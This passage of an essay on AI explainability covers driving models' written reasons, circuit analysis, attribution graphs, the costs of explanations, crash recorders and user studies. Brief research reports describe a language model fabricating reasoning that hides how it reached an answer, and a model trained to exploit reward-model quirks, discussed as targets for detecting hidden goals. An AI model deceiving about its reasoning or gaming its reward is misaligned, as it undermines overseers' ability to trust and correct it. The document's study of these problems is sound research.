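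An investigator can still experiment on the recording by editing out the cyclist and running the network again. If the network plans to brake with the cyclist in the picture and to keep going without her, her part of the image made the difference. That finding is sound and useful, but it doesn't show that the network recognised a cyclist, because a network that reacts to any dark moving shape at the roadside would give the same result. The edited patch may also look strange enough to affect the plan by itself. Some end-to-end systems also display detected objects on a screen. Unless the planner uses those detections, the display shows what another part of the network has found, not why the car braked.

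Vision-language-action models seem to combine the advantages of both. They build on models that process text and images together, and they can write a reason before they produce a plan.

### Do the written reasons drive the car?

*Alpamayo-R1* describes one of these systems. A model called Cosmos-Reason takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, then writes a short text linking a driving decision to its causes. A second part, the action expert, then produces a path for roughly the next six seconds. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds.

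NVIDIA trained the system on examples of reasons that name a specific decision and the visible evidence for it, avoiding vague phrases such as "be cautious" and references to events the car could not have seen yet. It then used reinforcement learning to reward good reasons and agreement between the reason and the path. By NVIDIA's own measurements, this stage improved the quality of the reasons by 45%, as graded by another large model, and their consistency with the car's actions by 37%. Compared with a version that only plans paths, the full system planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases and left the road 35% less often in simulation.

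Consistency is weaker than soundness. A written reason such as "slowing for the cyclist" is consistent with a car that slows down, even if the same internal signal produced both and the written reason had no effect on the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert can access the first model's internal states for the images, the motion history, the instructions and the written reason. The action expert could therefore plan from the images without using the written reason.

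Better driving also does not show that the text affects the decision to brake. Learning to write reasons may have improved the internal states that the planner uses, which would improve the driving even if the text had no effect when the car braked.

The direct test is to change the text while keeping the images the same. If replacing "slowing for the cyclist" with "road clear, keeping speed" leaves the path unchanged, the text did not drive that decision. If the path changes, the text affects it, although other things may too. Song and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on other driving models in *More Than Meets the Eye?* Removing information about the car's own motion and route made the planning much worse, while removing the written reasoning made little difference. They suspect that the reasoning in such systems is mostly a by-product of training. They did not test Alpamayo, whose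 training explicitly rewards consistency, so their result is a reason to run the test on Alpamayo but does not establish what it would find.

Language models can write misleading reasons for their answers. In one case that Anthropic's researchers traced, a model worked backwards from a target answer to a calculation and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it, but its written steps read like an ordinary calculation.

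How much this matters depends on the reader. A passenger mostly wants to know what the car is about to do and roughly why, so a text that reliably matches the car's behaviour may be enough. An investigator needs to know what would have happened if the cyclist hadn't been there, and can't infer that from a text that merely accompanies the decision.

### Measuring whether a circuit is complete

Researchers who distrust what a language model writes about itself can look at its internal calculations. In this field, called mechanistic interpretability, they often search for a circuit, a subset of the model's components that performs a particular task.

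In a well-known example, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the small language model GPT-2 continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads, the components that move information between words. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* discusses the three tests that Wang and colleagues proposed for such a circuit. Let *M* be the full model, *C* the circuit, and *F* a measure of performance, such as how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John".

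- The circuit is faithful if |*F*(*C*) − *F*(*M*)| is small, so that the circuit performs about as well alone as the whole model does.
- It is complete if |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| is small for every subset *K* of the circuit, so that the circuit and the model still match when researchers disable the same parts of both.
- It is minimal if it contains no components that make no difference.

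The second test makes sense because a model can have backups. In GPT-2, some heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. When the researchers disabled them, other heads that had done little before took over. A circuit that left out the backups would look perfect while the main heads worked, but it would fail once they were disabled, even though the full model would keep working. Someone who relied on that circuit to switch off an unwanted behaviour would find that the behaviour continued.

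"Faithful" is weaker here than "sound", because it only compares the circuit's performance with the model's. "Complete" is also relative to one task, so a complete circuit for picking the right name doesn't explain how the model writes poetry.

Backups also make circuits hard to find. If either of two components is enough to produce an output, as in a logical OR, disabling one changes nothing, so a search that disables components one at a time misses both. Starting from a broken model and repairing components one at a time finds both parts of an OR, but it misses an AND, where repairing one component has no effect until the other works too. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) therefore combines the two kinds of intervention and uses the differences between their results to tell ANDs from ORs.

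### Anthropic's attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on tracing how a commercial language model produces a single output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

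The individual units of a language model, its neurons, are difficult to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore worked as follows:

1. They trained a replacement for the layers that contain these neurons. It has 30 million units called features, only a few hundred of which are active at a time. Many respond to something a person can name, such as the state of Texas.
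2. They ran a prompt and added "error nodes" to make up the difference between the replacement and the original. They also took the model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves between words, as given.
3. They calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to other features and to the output. The result is an attribution graph.
4. They removed the nodes and connections that contributed least, and grouped similar features by hand.
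5. They tested the result by strengthening or suppressing groups of features in the original model.

Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, which nobody could have learned from the answer alone.

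#### How much a graph covers

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the calculation a graph accounts for. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or words of the prompt rather than from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that one can trace back to the prompt.

Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature in turn gets 80% from the prompt and 20% from another error node. The completeness score is 0.8, because 80% of the input at each step comes from something other than an error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because only 64% of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues report scores of 0.80 and 0.61 for one of their example graphs.

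Pruning makes a graph readable but lowers the scores. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, they give these figures:

| Nodes in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This is an unusually concrete example of the trade-off between completeness and ease of reading that Gilpin and colleagues described, though it covers only one prompt. The papers' simplified diagrams leave out even more, and the researchers did not measure how much.

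Even a graph with high scores could misdescribe the original model. The replacement may reach the same result in a different way, and without error nodes it often reaches a different result. On a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement picked the same next word as the original for only half of the test prompts, though the researchers had left out the easiest ones. The labels can also be wrong. Even for addition, where the researchers could check every case, they labeled a feature as representing sums ending in 5 when it represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

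#### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they warn that even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. When the method works, an experienced analyst usually gets the overall picture within one or two hours, but follow-up experiments take more time. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic reports a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words.

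Attention causes many of the method's failures. When asked in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature for words that follow "(B)", but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. That step happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

Other failures come from the error nodes. In one case, the model refused a request for malware that was disguised with odd capital letters and scrambled words. Nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This is a problem for a safety tool, because attackers are especially likely to write prompts like that.

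#### Progress since then

Much of the later work makes the method less laborious or more widely available. Anthropic (2025) released tools in May that generate attribution graphs for openly available models. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to group features, which had been done by hand. On prompts like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate step in 97 out of 100 cases. They also annotated 1,000 graphs automatically and had a language model select the ones worth a person's attention. This saves the analyst time but does not address the error nodes.

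Neuronpedia, a public platform for this kind of research, now offers circuit tracing that covers attention patterns, which were previously missing. Learned features may also be less essential than they seemed. *ADAG* (2026) cites a finding by Arora and colleagues that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be about as small as circuits made of learned features.

*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a model is needed to reproduce its output. A small part, mostly from the early layers, was enough to reconstruct the most probable next words. An explanation of a typical answer may therefore need to cover only a small part of the model, though a rare answer may depend on parts that this explanation would leave out.

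Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most of the weights are zero, so that each task uses fewer connections and its circuit is easier to understand. This follows Rudin's advice in spirit, but training such models is expensive, and so far they are far less capable than commercial ones.

### Does safety require the whole mechanism?

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to understand language models almost completely or instead to develop partial checks for specific dangers, such as a model that deceives its users.

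In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the ambitious goal to a wide audience in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He described it as the equivalent of "a highly precise and accurate MRI that would fully reveal the inner workings" of a model (quoted by Manton Reece, 2025). He set Anthropic the more modest target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, according to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models*. Anthropic could meet this target without fully revealing a model's inner workings, just as a scan can find most tumours without explaining how the body works.

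Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has given up on fully understanding a model. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a 2025 interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours, he says the idea "hasn't really panned out", and the host, Robert Wiblin, sums up his view as the most ambitious vision being "probably dead". Nanda sees no realistic prospect of researchers understanding enough of the messy details to give robust guarantees.

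Nanda's team set out its alternative in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends working directly on problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. It advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, including reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop complicated ones only when those fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic, where researchers wanted to know how a Claude model behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested. Simple steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, worked better than more complex methods.

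Lindsey and colleagues report a different kind of partial check, on a model that other researchers had trained to cater to known quirks in the program that scores its answers. One quirk was that the program gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "chocolate". The graph included features that represent these quirks, and suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". Lindsey and colleagues found this without needing to understand the rest of the model, although it helped that they knew what to look for.

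A partial check gives much better evidence when it finds something than when it finds nothing. Let *p* be the probability that a model has a hidden goal before the check, and *d* the probability that the check would detect it. If the check finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the remaining probability is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

With *p* at 10%, a clean result lowers the probability of a problem only to about 7% if *d* is 30%, but to about 0.5% if *d* is 95%. Lindsey and colleagues don't put a number on *d* for their own method, but they think the method is very likely to miss safety-relevant calculations, so failing to find a problem should reassure people only modestly.

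This supports part of each position. Those who want near-complete understanding are right that a collection of partial checks cannot rule out every danger, just as passing a list of tests cannot prove that a car drives safely everywhere. But nobody has a near-complete account of any large model, and the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues became much weaker when the explanation was only slightly wrong. Meanwhile, researchers can estimate *d* for specific dangers by planting problems in models and counting how many the check finds. This is the sort of proxy task that Nanda's team has in mind. The estimate may be too optimistic, because goals that arise on their own during training could be harder to find than planted ones.

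Critics of the pragmatic approach worry about how its proxies will affect research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* grants that the approach is appealing but calls it "quietly broken", and objects to judging interpretability tools by whether they improve a chosen metric. The concern is reasonable, because a steering method can improve a test score without anyone learning why the model behaved badly, and then nobody knows whether the improvement will hold outside the test. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raised the broader objection that people can rarely say in advance how a major discovery will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what mechanics and evolution would lead to, especially before they had the theories.

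The post leaves room for curiosity, but recommends that researchers start in a setting that is likely to be useful, limit the time they spend exploring, and then validate their findings on a proxy task. So the disagreement is partly about how long a line of research deserves support before it improves anything measurable. The answer probably depends on how soon one expects dangerous models, since a theory that takes twenty years to become useful would help little if those models arrive in three.

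## Counting the costs of an explanation

Even when a model's structure makes an explanation possible, somebody has to build the explanation, store the data behind it and read it. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) uses a smart toaster to show that this work isn't always worthwhile. If the toaster had to explain why it classifies the bread as ready, the engineering problems or the legal risks might stop a company from making it smart at all. According to the paper, though, society may well accept a loan model that costs more and predicts slightly less accurately, because people can then check it for discrimination.

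They suggest that society expects an explanation when a decision affected someone else, when knowing whether it was a mistake would be useful, and when there is some reason to suspect that it was. A toaster that burns toast barely meets these conditions, because its owner can see the mistake and turn down the dial. A self-driving car that veers off an empty road meets all of them.

A doctor who is sued can usually still give reasons for a diagnosis, but a computer system keeps only the information its designers chose to have it store. A carmaker therefore has to decide what its systems will record before anyone knows which decisions will need explaining.

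### Choosing the level with the largest net benefit

A method for making such choices comes from Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*. It has three steps:

1. Establish the context. This includes the reader's expertise and available time, the harm the system could do, the law, and any practical need for an explanation, such as safety certification.
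2. Examine the technical tools. Some methods probe a finished model by varying its inputs, and others build the explanation into the model.
3. Choose how detailed the global and local explanations should be, including what to log and for how long. The best choice has the largest total benefit to society after subtracting the total cost to society.

They also write that explanations are socially useful only when their benefits exceed their costs. This is a weaker test, and several options can pass it. The following invented figures for a fleet of cars are in millions of dollars a year.

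| What the cars record | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few seconds of speed and braking before each crash | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| The same, plus detected objects and planned paths | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| The same, plus all raw sensor data | 14 | 11 | 3 |

All three options pass the weaker test, but the second is clearly the best. Moving from the second to the third adds only 2 million in benefits for another 8 million in costs. The benefits should also exclude anything a cheaper method, such as crash statistics, could provide.

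### The seven costs

Beaudouin and colleagues name seven kinds of cost. The driving examples in the table are invented.

| Cost | How it arises | Example in driving |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers have to build the explanation function, and one design rarely suits every use and country | Passengers need a simple display, and investigators need a separate tool |
| Lost accuracy | People choose a model that performs worse because it is easier to explain | A company rejects the planner with the fewest crashes because it can't give reasons |
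| Decision logs | Storage costs money, and keeping personal data can conflict with privacy law | The cameras record people on the pavement who never agreed to it |
| Trade secrets | Competitors can use what a company discloses | A rival learns how the planner weighs comfort against progress |
| Conflict with security and other policies | People can exploit what they learn about the system | Thieves learn how to make a delivery van stop |
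| Lost flexibility | Giving a reason commits the developer to the same rule in future | A company that has said its cars stop for anyone at the kerb has to justify a later exception |
| Slower innovation | An extra requirement delays the product | An improvement to the brakes waits for a revised explanation |

Lost accuracy can be expensive. Beaudouin and colleagues cite estimates that criminal transfers make up 1–2% of the world's GDP and that the authorities seize less than 1% of this money, so even a small improvement in detection might be worth a lot. Banks have named explainability as one reason for not using more accurate detection systems. However, Rudin's work shows that researchers disagree about how much accuracy an explainable model has to lose.

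The seven costs can't simply be added up. Design work and slower innovation overlap, because the weeks engineers spend on an explanation often delay the product. Lost flexibility hurts the company but may benefit pedestrians, who can rely on a car that keeps to its stated rule. Some costs also depend on who gets the explanation. If a company shows the planner's details to a regulator in confidence, rivals and thieves learn nothing from them.

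### The price of an exact calculation

An explanation can also take a lot of computing time. A popular way to explain a single output is to score each feature, meaning each input to the model, by how much it contributed. This is difficult because one feature's effect often depends on the others. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compare the problem to dividing a company's profit among its employees when each one's contribution depends on who else has come to work.

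The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, solves this by averaging the amount a feature adds to the output over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a planner slows a car by 10 km/h for a wet road, 20 km/h for a cyclist ahead, and 40 km/h for both.

| Order | Cyclist adds | Wet road adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist first, then wet road | 20 | 20 |
| Wet road first, then cyclist | 30 | 10 |
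| Average (the Shapley value) | 25 | 15 |

The two Shapley values add up to 40, so they account for the whole reduction in speed.

For *n* features, let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when the features in the set *S* have their actual values and all the others have a baseline value, such as "no cyclist" or "dry road". The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = (1/*n*) Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|).

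The sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of such sets of that size.

Twenty features can be added in 20! orders, or about 2.4 quintillion. But the amount a feature adds depends only on which features came before it, not on their order, so the calculation only needs *v* for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets of the features. If one run of the model takes a millisecond, the whole calculation takes about 17 minutes. With 40 features, it would take about 35 years.

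Sampling avoids most of this work by running the model on only some of the subsets. Musco and Witter (2024) prove in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that a number of runs roughly proportional to *n* log *n* is enough for a good estimate. In one experiment, they used five runs per feature, which would mean 100 runs for 20 features instead of more than a million. Their estimates had about half the error of those from Kernel SHAP, a widely used sampling method.

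Sampling guarantees a limit on the error only with a chosen probability. The limit applies to the overall error, so the value for a single feature may be further off. Two runs can also give different results. If two features have almost equal values, a lender might tell the same applicant on Monday that debts were the main reason for the refusal, and on Tuesday that income was.

For models made of decision trees, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, use the structure of the trees to calculate exact Shapley values quickly, in polynomial time. They estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain the predictions in one kidney disease data set, and more than three years to measure how pairs of features interact. But their algorithm works only for trees. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*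 (2025) extends fast exact methods to some other types of model and definitions of the Shapley value, but proves that the calculation is intractable for neural networks even in simplified settings.

An exact value can still mislead because it depends on which baseline somebody chooses. Chen and colleagues describe a model in which a person's sex affects the output. With a baseline of zero for every feature, being male gets a score of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, although the two models are equivalent. Averaging over many baselines makes the choice less arbitrary, but with 100 baselines the 20-feature calculation needs about 105 million model runs.

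Answering the reader's question often takes much less computation. An investigator may want to know what the planner would have done without the cyclist. One extra run shows that the planner would have slowed the car by 10 km/h instead of 40, a difference of 30. The Shapley value of 25 took more runs to calculate and doesn't answer this question.

### What a car should record

An investigator can rerun a planner only if the car kept the necessary data. *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (2020), a shorter paper by Beaudouin and colleagues, names storing decision logs as one of the biggest costs of local explanations. The amount of storage depends heavily on what the log contains.

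Most cars already have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of technical data around a crash. The American road safety agency, NHTSA, doesn't require these recorders, but it sets standards for those that carmakers install. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extends the pre-crash record from 5 seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. The longer record covers up to seven measurements: speed, throttle, brake, engine speed, anti-lock brakes, stability control and steering. A recorder that saves all seven will store 7 × 20 × 10 = 1,400 readings, compared with 70 before. Assuming two bytes per reading, that is 2.8 kilobytes.

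A log of the car's decisions would need more space. Suppose the car saves 40 numbers for each of 50 nearby objects, including its label, position and predicted path, ten times a second, the rate in the American rule. At four bytes per number, this is 80 kilobytes a second. Raw images need far more space. A camera recording 30 uncompressed pictures a second, each with 1,920 × 1,080 pixels at three bytes per pixel, produces about 187 megabytes a second, so eight cameras produce about 1.5 gigabytes a second. These assumptions are illustrative and do not describe a particular car.

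| Record | 20 seconds | Three hours | Can answer | Cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event record | 2.8 kB | Not kept | How fast was the car going, and when did it brake or steer? | Did it detect anyone? |
| Decision log | 1.6 MB | 0.9 GB | What did it detect, predict and plan? | Was there anyone it failed to detect? |
| Raw camera data | 30 GB | 16 TB | Who was visible? With the same software, what would the car have done if the scene had been different? | What did the car do with the images, if the software is unavailable? |

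The three-hour column comes from Winfield and Jirotka's proposal to give robots the equivalent of a flight recorder. According to Beaudouin and colleagues, Winfield and Jirotka expected such a recorder in a self-driving car to hold only the last three hours of driving. Compression would shrink the images a great deal, but even at a hundredth of their original size, three hours would take up about 160 gigabytes.

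The decision log seems the most useful item in this table for its size, since it lets investigators answer the most important questions about a crash with a tiny fraction of the raw data. But it only works well for modular cars. An end-to-end car may have no labels or predicted paths to save, so investigators depend much more on the raw data. A carmaker comparing the two designs should count this as a disadvantage of the end-to-end design.

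#### Why a few kilobytes can be expensive

The number of bytes in a record is a poor guide to its cost. Carmakers objected to the new American rule because a crash can cut off the car's main battery, and the recorder then needs enough backup power to finish saving. Suppliers said that 20 seconds of data might require larger capacitors, new circuit boards and new crash tests. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the change needed only minimal software work and a little more memory.

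NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) largely gave the industry the time it wanted. The original deadline was September 2027, but now a quarter of each large manufacturer's new cars with recorders must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. The agency estimates that the delay will save the industry between $36 million and $90 million. One carmakers' association had warned that the earlier date might lead some companies to disable their recorders, which the law allows. Requiring better records by that date could therefore have left investigators with no records from those companies' cars.

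The 20-second length is a compromise. Researchers at Virginia Tech found that the old five-second records missed the start of the driver's steering in 64% of intersection crashes and 80% of rear-end crashes. Twenty seconds would capture what drivers did before a crash in about 90% of the cases studied. If intersection crashes were excluded, 12.3 seconds would have been enough.

These records mostly help explain what human drivers did. For automated driving, UN News (2026) reports that regulations adopted in June require vehicles to carry a separate data storage system, so that safety-relevant data is available for oversight. A proposal from April, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. These could show an investigator a person the car never detected. Uncompressed images from one of the cameras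 above would take up about 2.6 gigabytes over those 14 seconds.

Industry groups want to store less data. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns that storing non-essential data would needlessly raise cloud storage costs. CLEPA represents European car suppliers, so it has an interest in a low requirement. Regulators have resisted some of this pressure. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May a UN working group chose ten readings a second over two for its next standard on event recorders, despite industry opposition.

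Privacy gives people outside the industry a reason to want shorter records too. Beaudouin and colleagues point out that an EU law required phone companies to keep connection data for up to two years, until the EU's top court struck it down for interfering too much with privacy. But if an automated passport gate at an airport keeps no record of why it rejected a traveller's face, the traveller cannot get an explanation, and it's hard for anyone to test whether the gate works worse for some skin colours. A car can reduce this conflict between privacy and explanation by continually overwriting its data and keeping only the seconds around a crash. However, this also erases data on near misses, which might have revealed the same fault before anyone got hurt.

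### The reader's attention

Explanations also take up readers' time. Beaudouin and colleagues treat this time as part of the context and leave it out of their seven costs, but it can easily exceed some of them. If a robotaxi company provides 500,000 rides a week and shows every passenger a message that takes five seconds to read, its passengers spend nearly 700 hours a week reading.

Reading an explanation can also be dangerous for someone supervising a moving car, because at 100 km/h the car travels about 56 metres in two seconds. Beaudouin and colleagues consider a driver whose car has failed to recognise a cyclist. The driver only needs to know that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist, because that is enough reason to take over. They argue that the detail an engineer needs could overwhelm the driver, but they didn't test this.

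Specialists' time can be just as scarce, since analyzing even one language-model prompt can take an experienced person an hour or two. Memory has become much cheaper over the decades, but people don't read much faster than they used to, so attention will probably make up a growing share of the resources an explanation requires. Layered explanations reduce the attention needed by starting with a short answer and letting readers ask for more, so only those who need the detail spend time on it.

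### Should net benefit decide?

Explanations often benefit people other than those who pay for them. Suppose a better crash log costs a carmaker $3 million, saves it $1 million in repairs, and is worth $5 million to other road users because it helps prevent crashes. Society gains $3 million overall, but the carmaker loses $2 million and has no financial reason to build the log. Developers may therefore explain too little if the choice is left to them.

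Beaudouin and colleagues agree, and say that regulation is needed because the makers and buyers of AI systems often ignore harms to other people. Regulation is a good answer in principle, but the regulator still has to find out what an explanation costs. The companies know this best, and they have a reason to exaggerate. In the dispute over event recorders, the industry and the campaigners disagreed even about whether the new rule required significant hardware changes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues noted in 2017 that there was little data on what it actually costs to get explanations from AI systems.

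The benefits are even harder to measure. Nobody knows how many crashes a better log will prevent, or what it is worth to a bereaved family to learn what happened. Beaudouin and colleagues reply that one can still list the benefits and score each as low, medium or high, for example. Listing them stops people from ignoring benefits that have no price. But the scores can't settle a close case, because the result depends on the number assigned to each score. If an explanation has one high benefit and two medium costs, the costs outweigh the benefit by 4 to 3 when low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, but the benefit outweighs the costs by 9 to 6 when they count as 1, 3 and 9.

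The delay saves carmakers $36 million to $90 million, which equals the value of about three to eight lives at the US government's 2020 figure of $11.6 million per statistical life. If earlier records would have prevented more deaths than that, the delay was a mistake. This estimate is rough because it ignores injuries and mixes dollars from different years, but it gives the two sides a specific number to argue about, and neither has to put a price on the explanation itself.

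A deeper objection is that some people may have a right to an explanation even if it costs more than it is worth to society. Adding up costs and benefits allows small savings for thousands of people to outweigh a serious loss to one. A teacher who loses a job because of a faulty score still has a complaint, even if checking the score would have been expensive.

Beaudouin and colleagues partly accept this for decisions by governments. They cite a case in which an American court held that teachers in Houston must be able to check and replicate the scores an algorithm gave them, as part of their constitutional right to due process. For private companies, they think a general duty to explain would be disproportionate, since a grocery store doesn't have to say why it no longer stocks a brand of crisps. They mainly use costs and benefits to decide what the law doesn't specify, such as the form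 of an explanation and its level of detail.

This compromise works as long as some adequate explanation is worth its cost. If none is, the net-benefit rule recommends giving no explanation, while a right to an explanation requires the organisation to pay for one or stop using the model. French law gives people this right for decisions that the government bases solely on an algorithm. The government must be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm worked in their case, and it may not use an algorithm that it can't explain in this way.

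## Testing whether the reader has been told enough

People may read an explanation and still be unable to do what they needed it for. Giving them a task that depends on the explanation is a better test than asking whether they understood it, because someone who has misread an explanation usually doesn't know it.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and proxies

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three ways to evaluate an explanation. The most convincing is application-grounded evaluation, in which the intended users try the explanation in their actual work. To test an explanation meant for crash investigators, a researcher would have them use it with the records of real crashes and count how often they found the cause. If the experts have little time, they can do a shorter or partial version of the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to compare the explanation with those that people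 write for each other. If investigators find 60% of the causes with the software's explanation and 80% with a colleague's notes, the software probably leaves out something useful.

Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task, often with members of the public instead of experts. For example, Siu and colleagues used a capture-the-flag game to test formal specifications. Such experiments are cheaper, but people playing a game may overlook things that a safety engineer would notice.

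Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers choose a measurable proxy for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree, and try to improve it. The completeness scores of Anthropic's attribution graphs are proxies of this kind. They don't measure whether an analyst who reads a graph can predict what the model will do next. Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them.

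Isaac Lage, Doshi-Velez, Kim and colleagues ran experiments of this sort in 2019, using sets of if-then rules. They varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms recurred, and asked people to do three kinds of task with them. More complex rules generally took longer to use. New concepts slowed people down most, and repeated terms had much less effect. The number of rules is therefore only a rough guide to how long an explanation takes to use. A short explanation full of new definitions may take longer than a longer one in familiar terms.

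### Predicting, changing and spotting errors

A simplified task still needs a question with a right answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest asking people to predict the model's output for a given input, or to say what would have to change to get a different output. They also mention finding errors as a goal of real applications. The table applies all three tasks to the invented decision tree that brakes for an obstacle within 30 metres, a red light or a speed over 50 km/h.

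| Task | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | An obstacle is 80 metres ahead, the light is green and the car is doing 30 km/h. What does the car do? | It keeps its speed |
| Say what would change it | The car braked at 60 km/h on an empty road with a green light. What would have to be different for it to keep its speed? | A speed of 50 km/h or less |
| Spot an error | The car will drive on snow at up to 50 km/h. Which test in the tree is dangerous? | The first, because the car may need more than 30 metres to stop |

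A reader can answer the first two questions just by following the tree. The third also requires some knowledge of braking. If snow limits the car's deceleration to 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs about 39 metres to stop from 50 km/h. A reader could predict every output of the tree correctly and still approve it for winter use.

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a similar split in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The models made the same predictions, but some used two features and others eight, and only some participants could see how the model calculated its answer. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its outputs, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see a model's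 workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, and the researchers suspect that these participants had too much information to take in. A company that wants its operators to catch a car's mistakes should therefore test whether they do, and not assume it from their ability to predict what the car will do.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe a simpler task, in which people see two explanations and choose the better one. This is easy to run, but it measures preference, and people may prefer an explanation that is wrong.

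Prediction tests need a baseline too. If the car keeps its speed in 90% of the test cases, a participant who always answers "it keeps its speed" scores 90% without reading anything. Researchers can account for this by choosing cases that the explanation helps to decide and by giving some participants no explanation.

*INSIGHTS* (2026) compared two ways of summarising how a model makes predictions from time series (measurements taken over time). Participants had to identify the model's behaviour, and guessing would have been right a third of the time. The 49 people who saw the new kind of summary were right 77% of the time, and the 54 who saw summaries based on an older method, ProtoDash, were right 68% of the time. Both groups clearly did better than guessing, but the difference between them is less certain, because a gap at least that large would appear about 8% of the time even if the methods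 were equally good. Participants also rated the new summaries as more complete, and this difference was statistically significant. A designer who looked only at the ratings would therefore be more confident in the new method than the accuracy results justify.

### Understanding, trust, comfort and performance

Studies of explanations often measure several outcomes, and it is easy to take an improvement in one as evidence for another.

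| Outcome | Typical measurement | Question about a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Right and wrong answers about the system | Will the car stop here? |
| Trust | Ratings of the system or of the explanation | Do you believe the reason the car gave? |
| Comfort | Ratings of safety and anxiety | Did you feel safe? |
| Task performance | Results of the reader's own work | Did the operator take over in time? |

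Whether to judge an explanation by the reader's comfort, understanding or reaction time depends on its purpose. A passenger can be comfortable in a car they misunderstand, and even a perfect understanding of the car doesn't guarantee that an operator will react in time. Comfort may be a reasonable goal for a passenger with no controls, but it's a poor one for somebody whose job is to notice danger.

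### A music recommender explained in four ways

Kulesza and colleagues studied how soundness and completeness affect people's mental models, their ideas of how a system works. They built a music recommender that first found artists by comparing each participant's favourites with the listening habits of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm. It then chose songs by a vote of 100 decision trees, based on features such as loudness and tempo.

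The 17 participants had no background in computer science. They listened to up to eight recommended songs, read explanations on paper and told a researcher why they thought the system had chosen each song. All of them saw a complete list of the features the system could use, but the rest of the explanation varied.

| Explanation | Reasons for choosing a song | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the real trees | All 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty and an overview of the process |
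| Sound, less complete | A sample of the real trees | Five similar listeners |
| Complete, unsound | A rule with a single feature that imitated the trees | All 15 similar listeners, the certainty and the overview |
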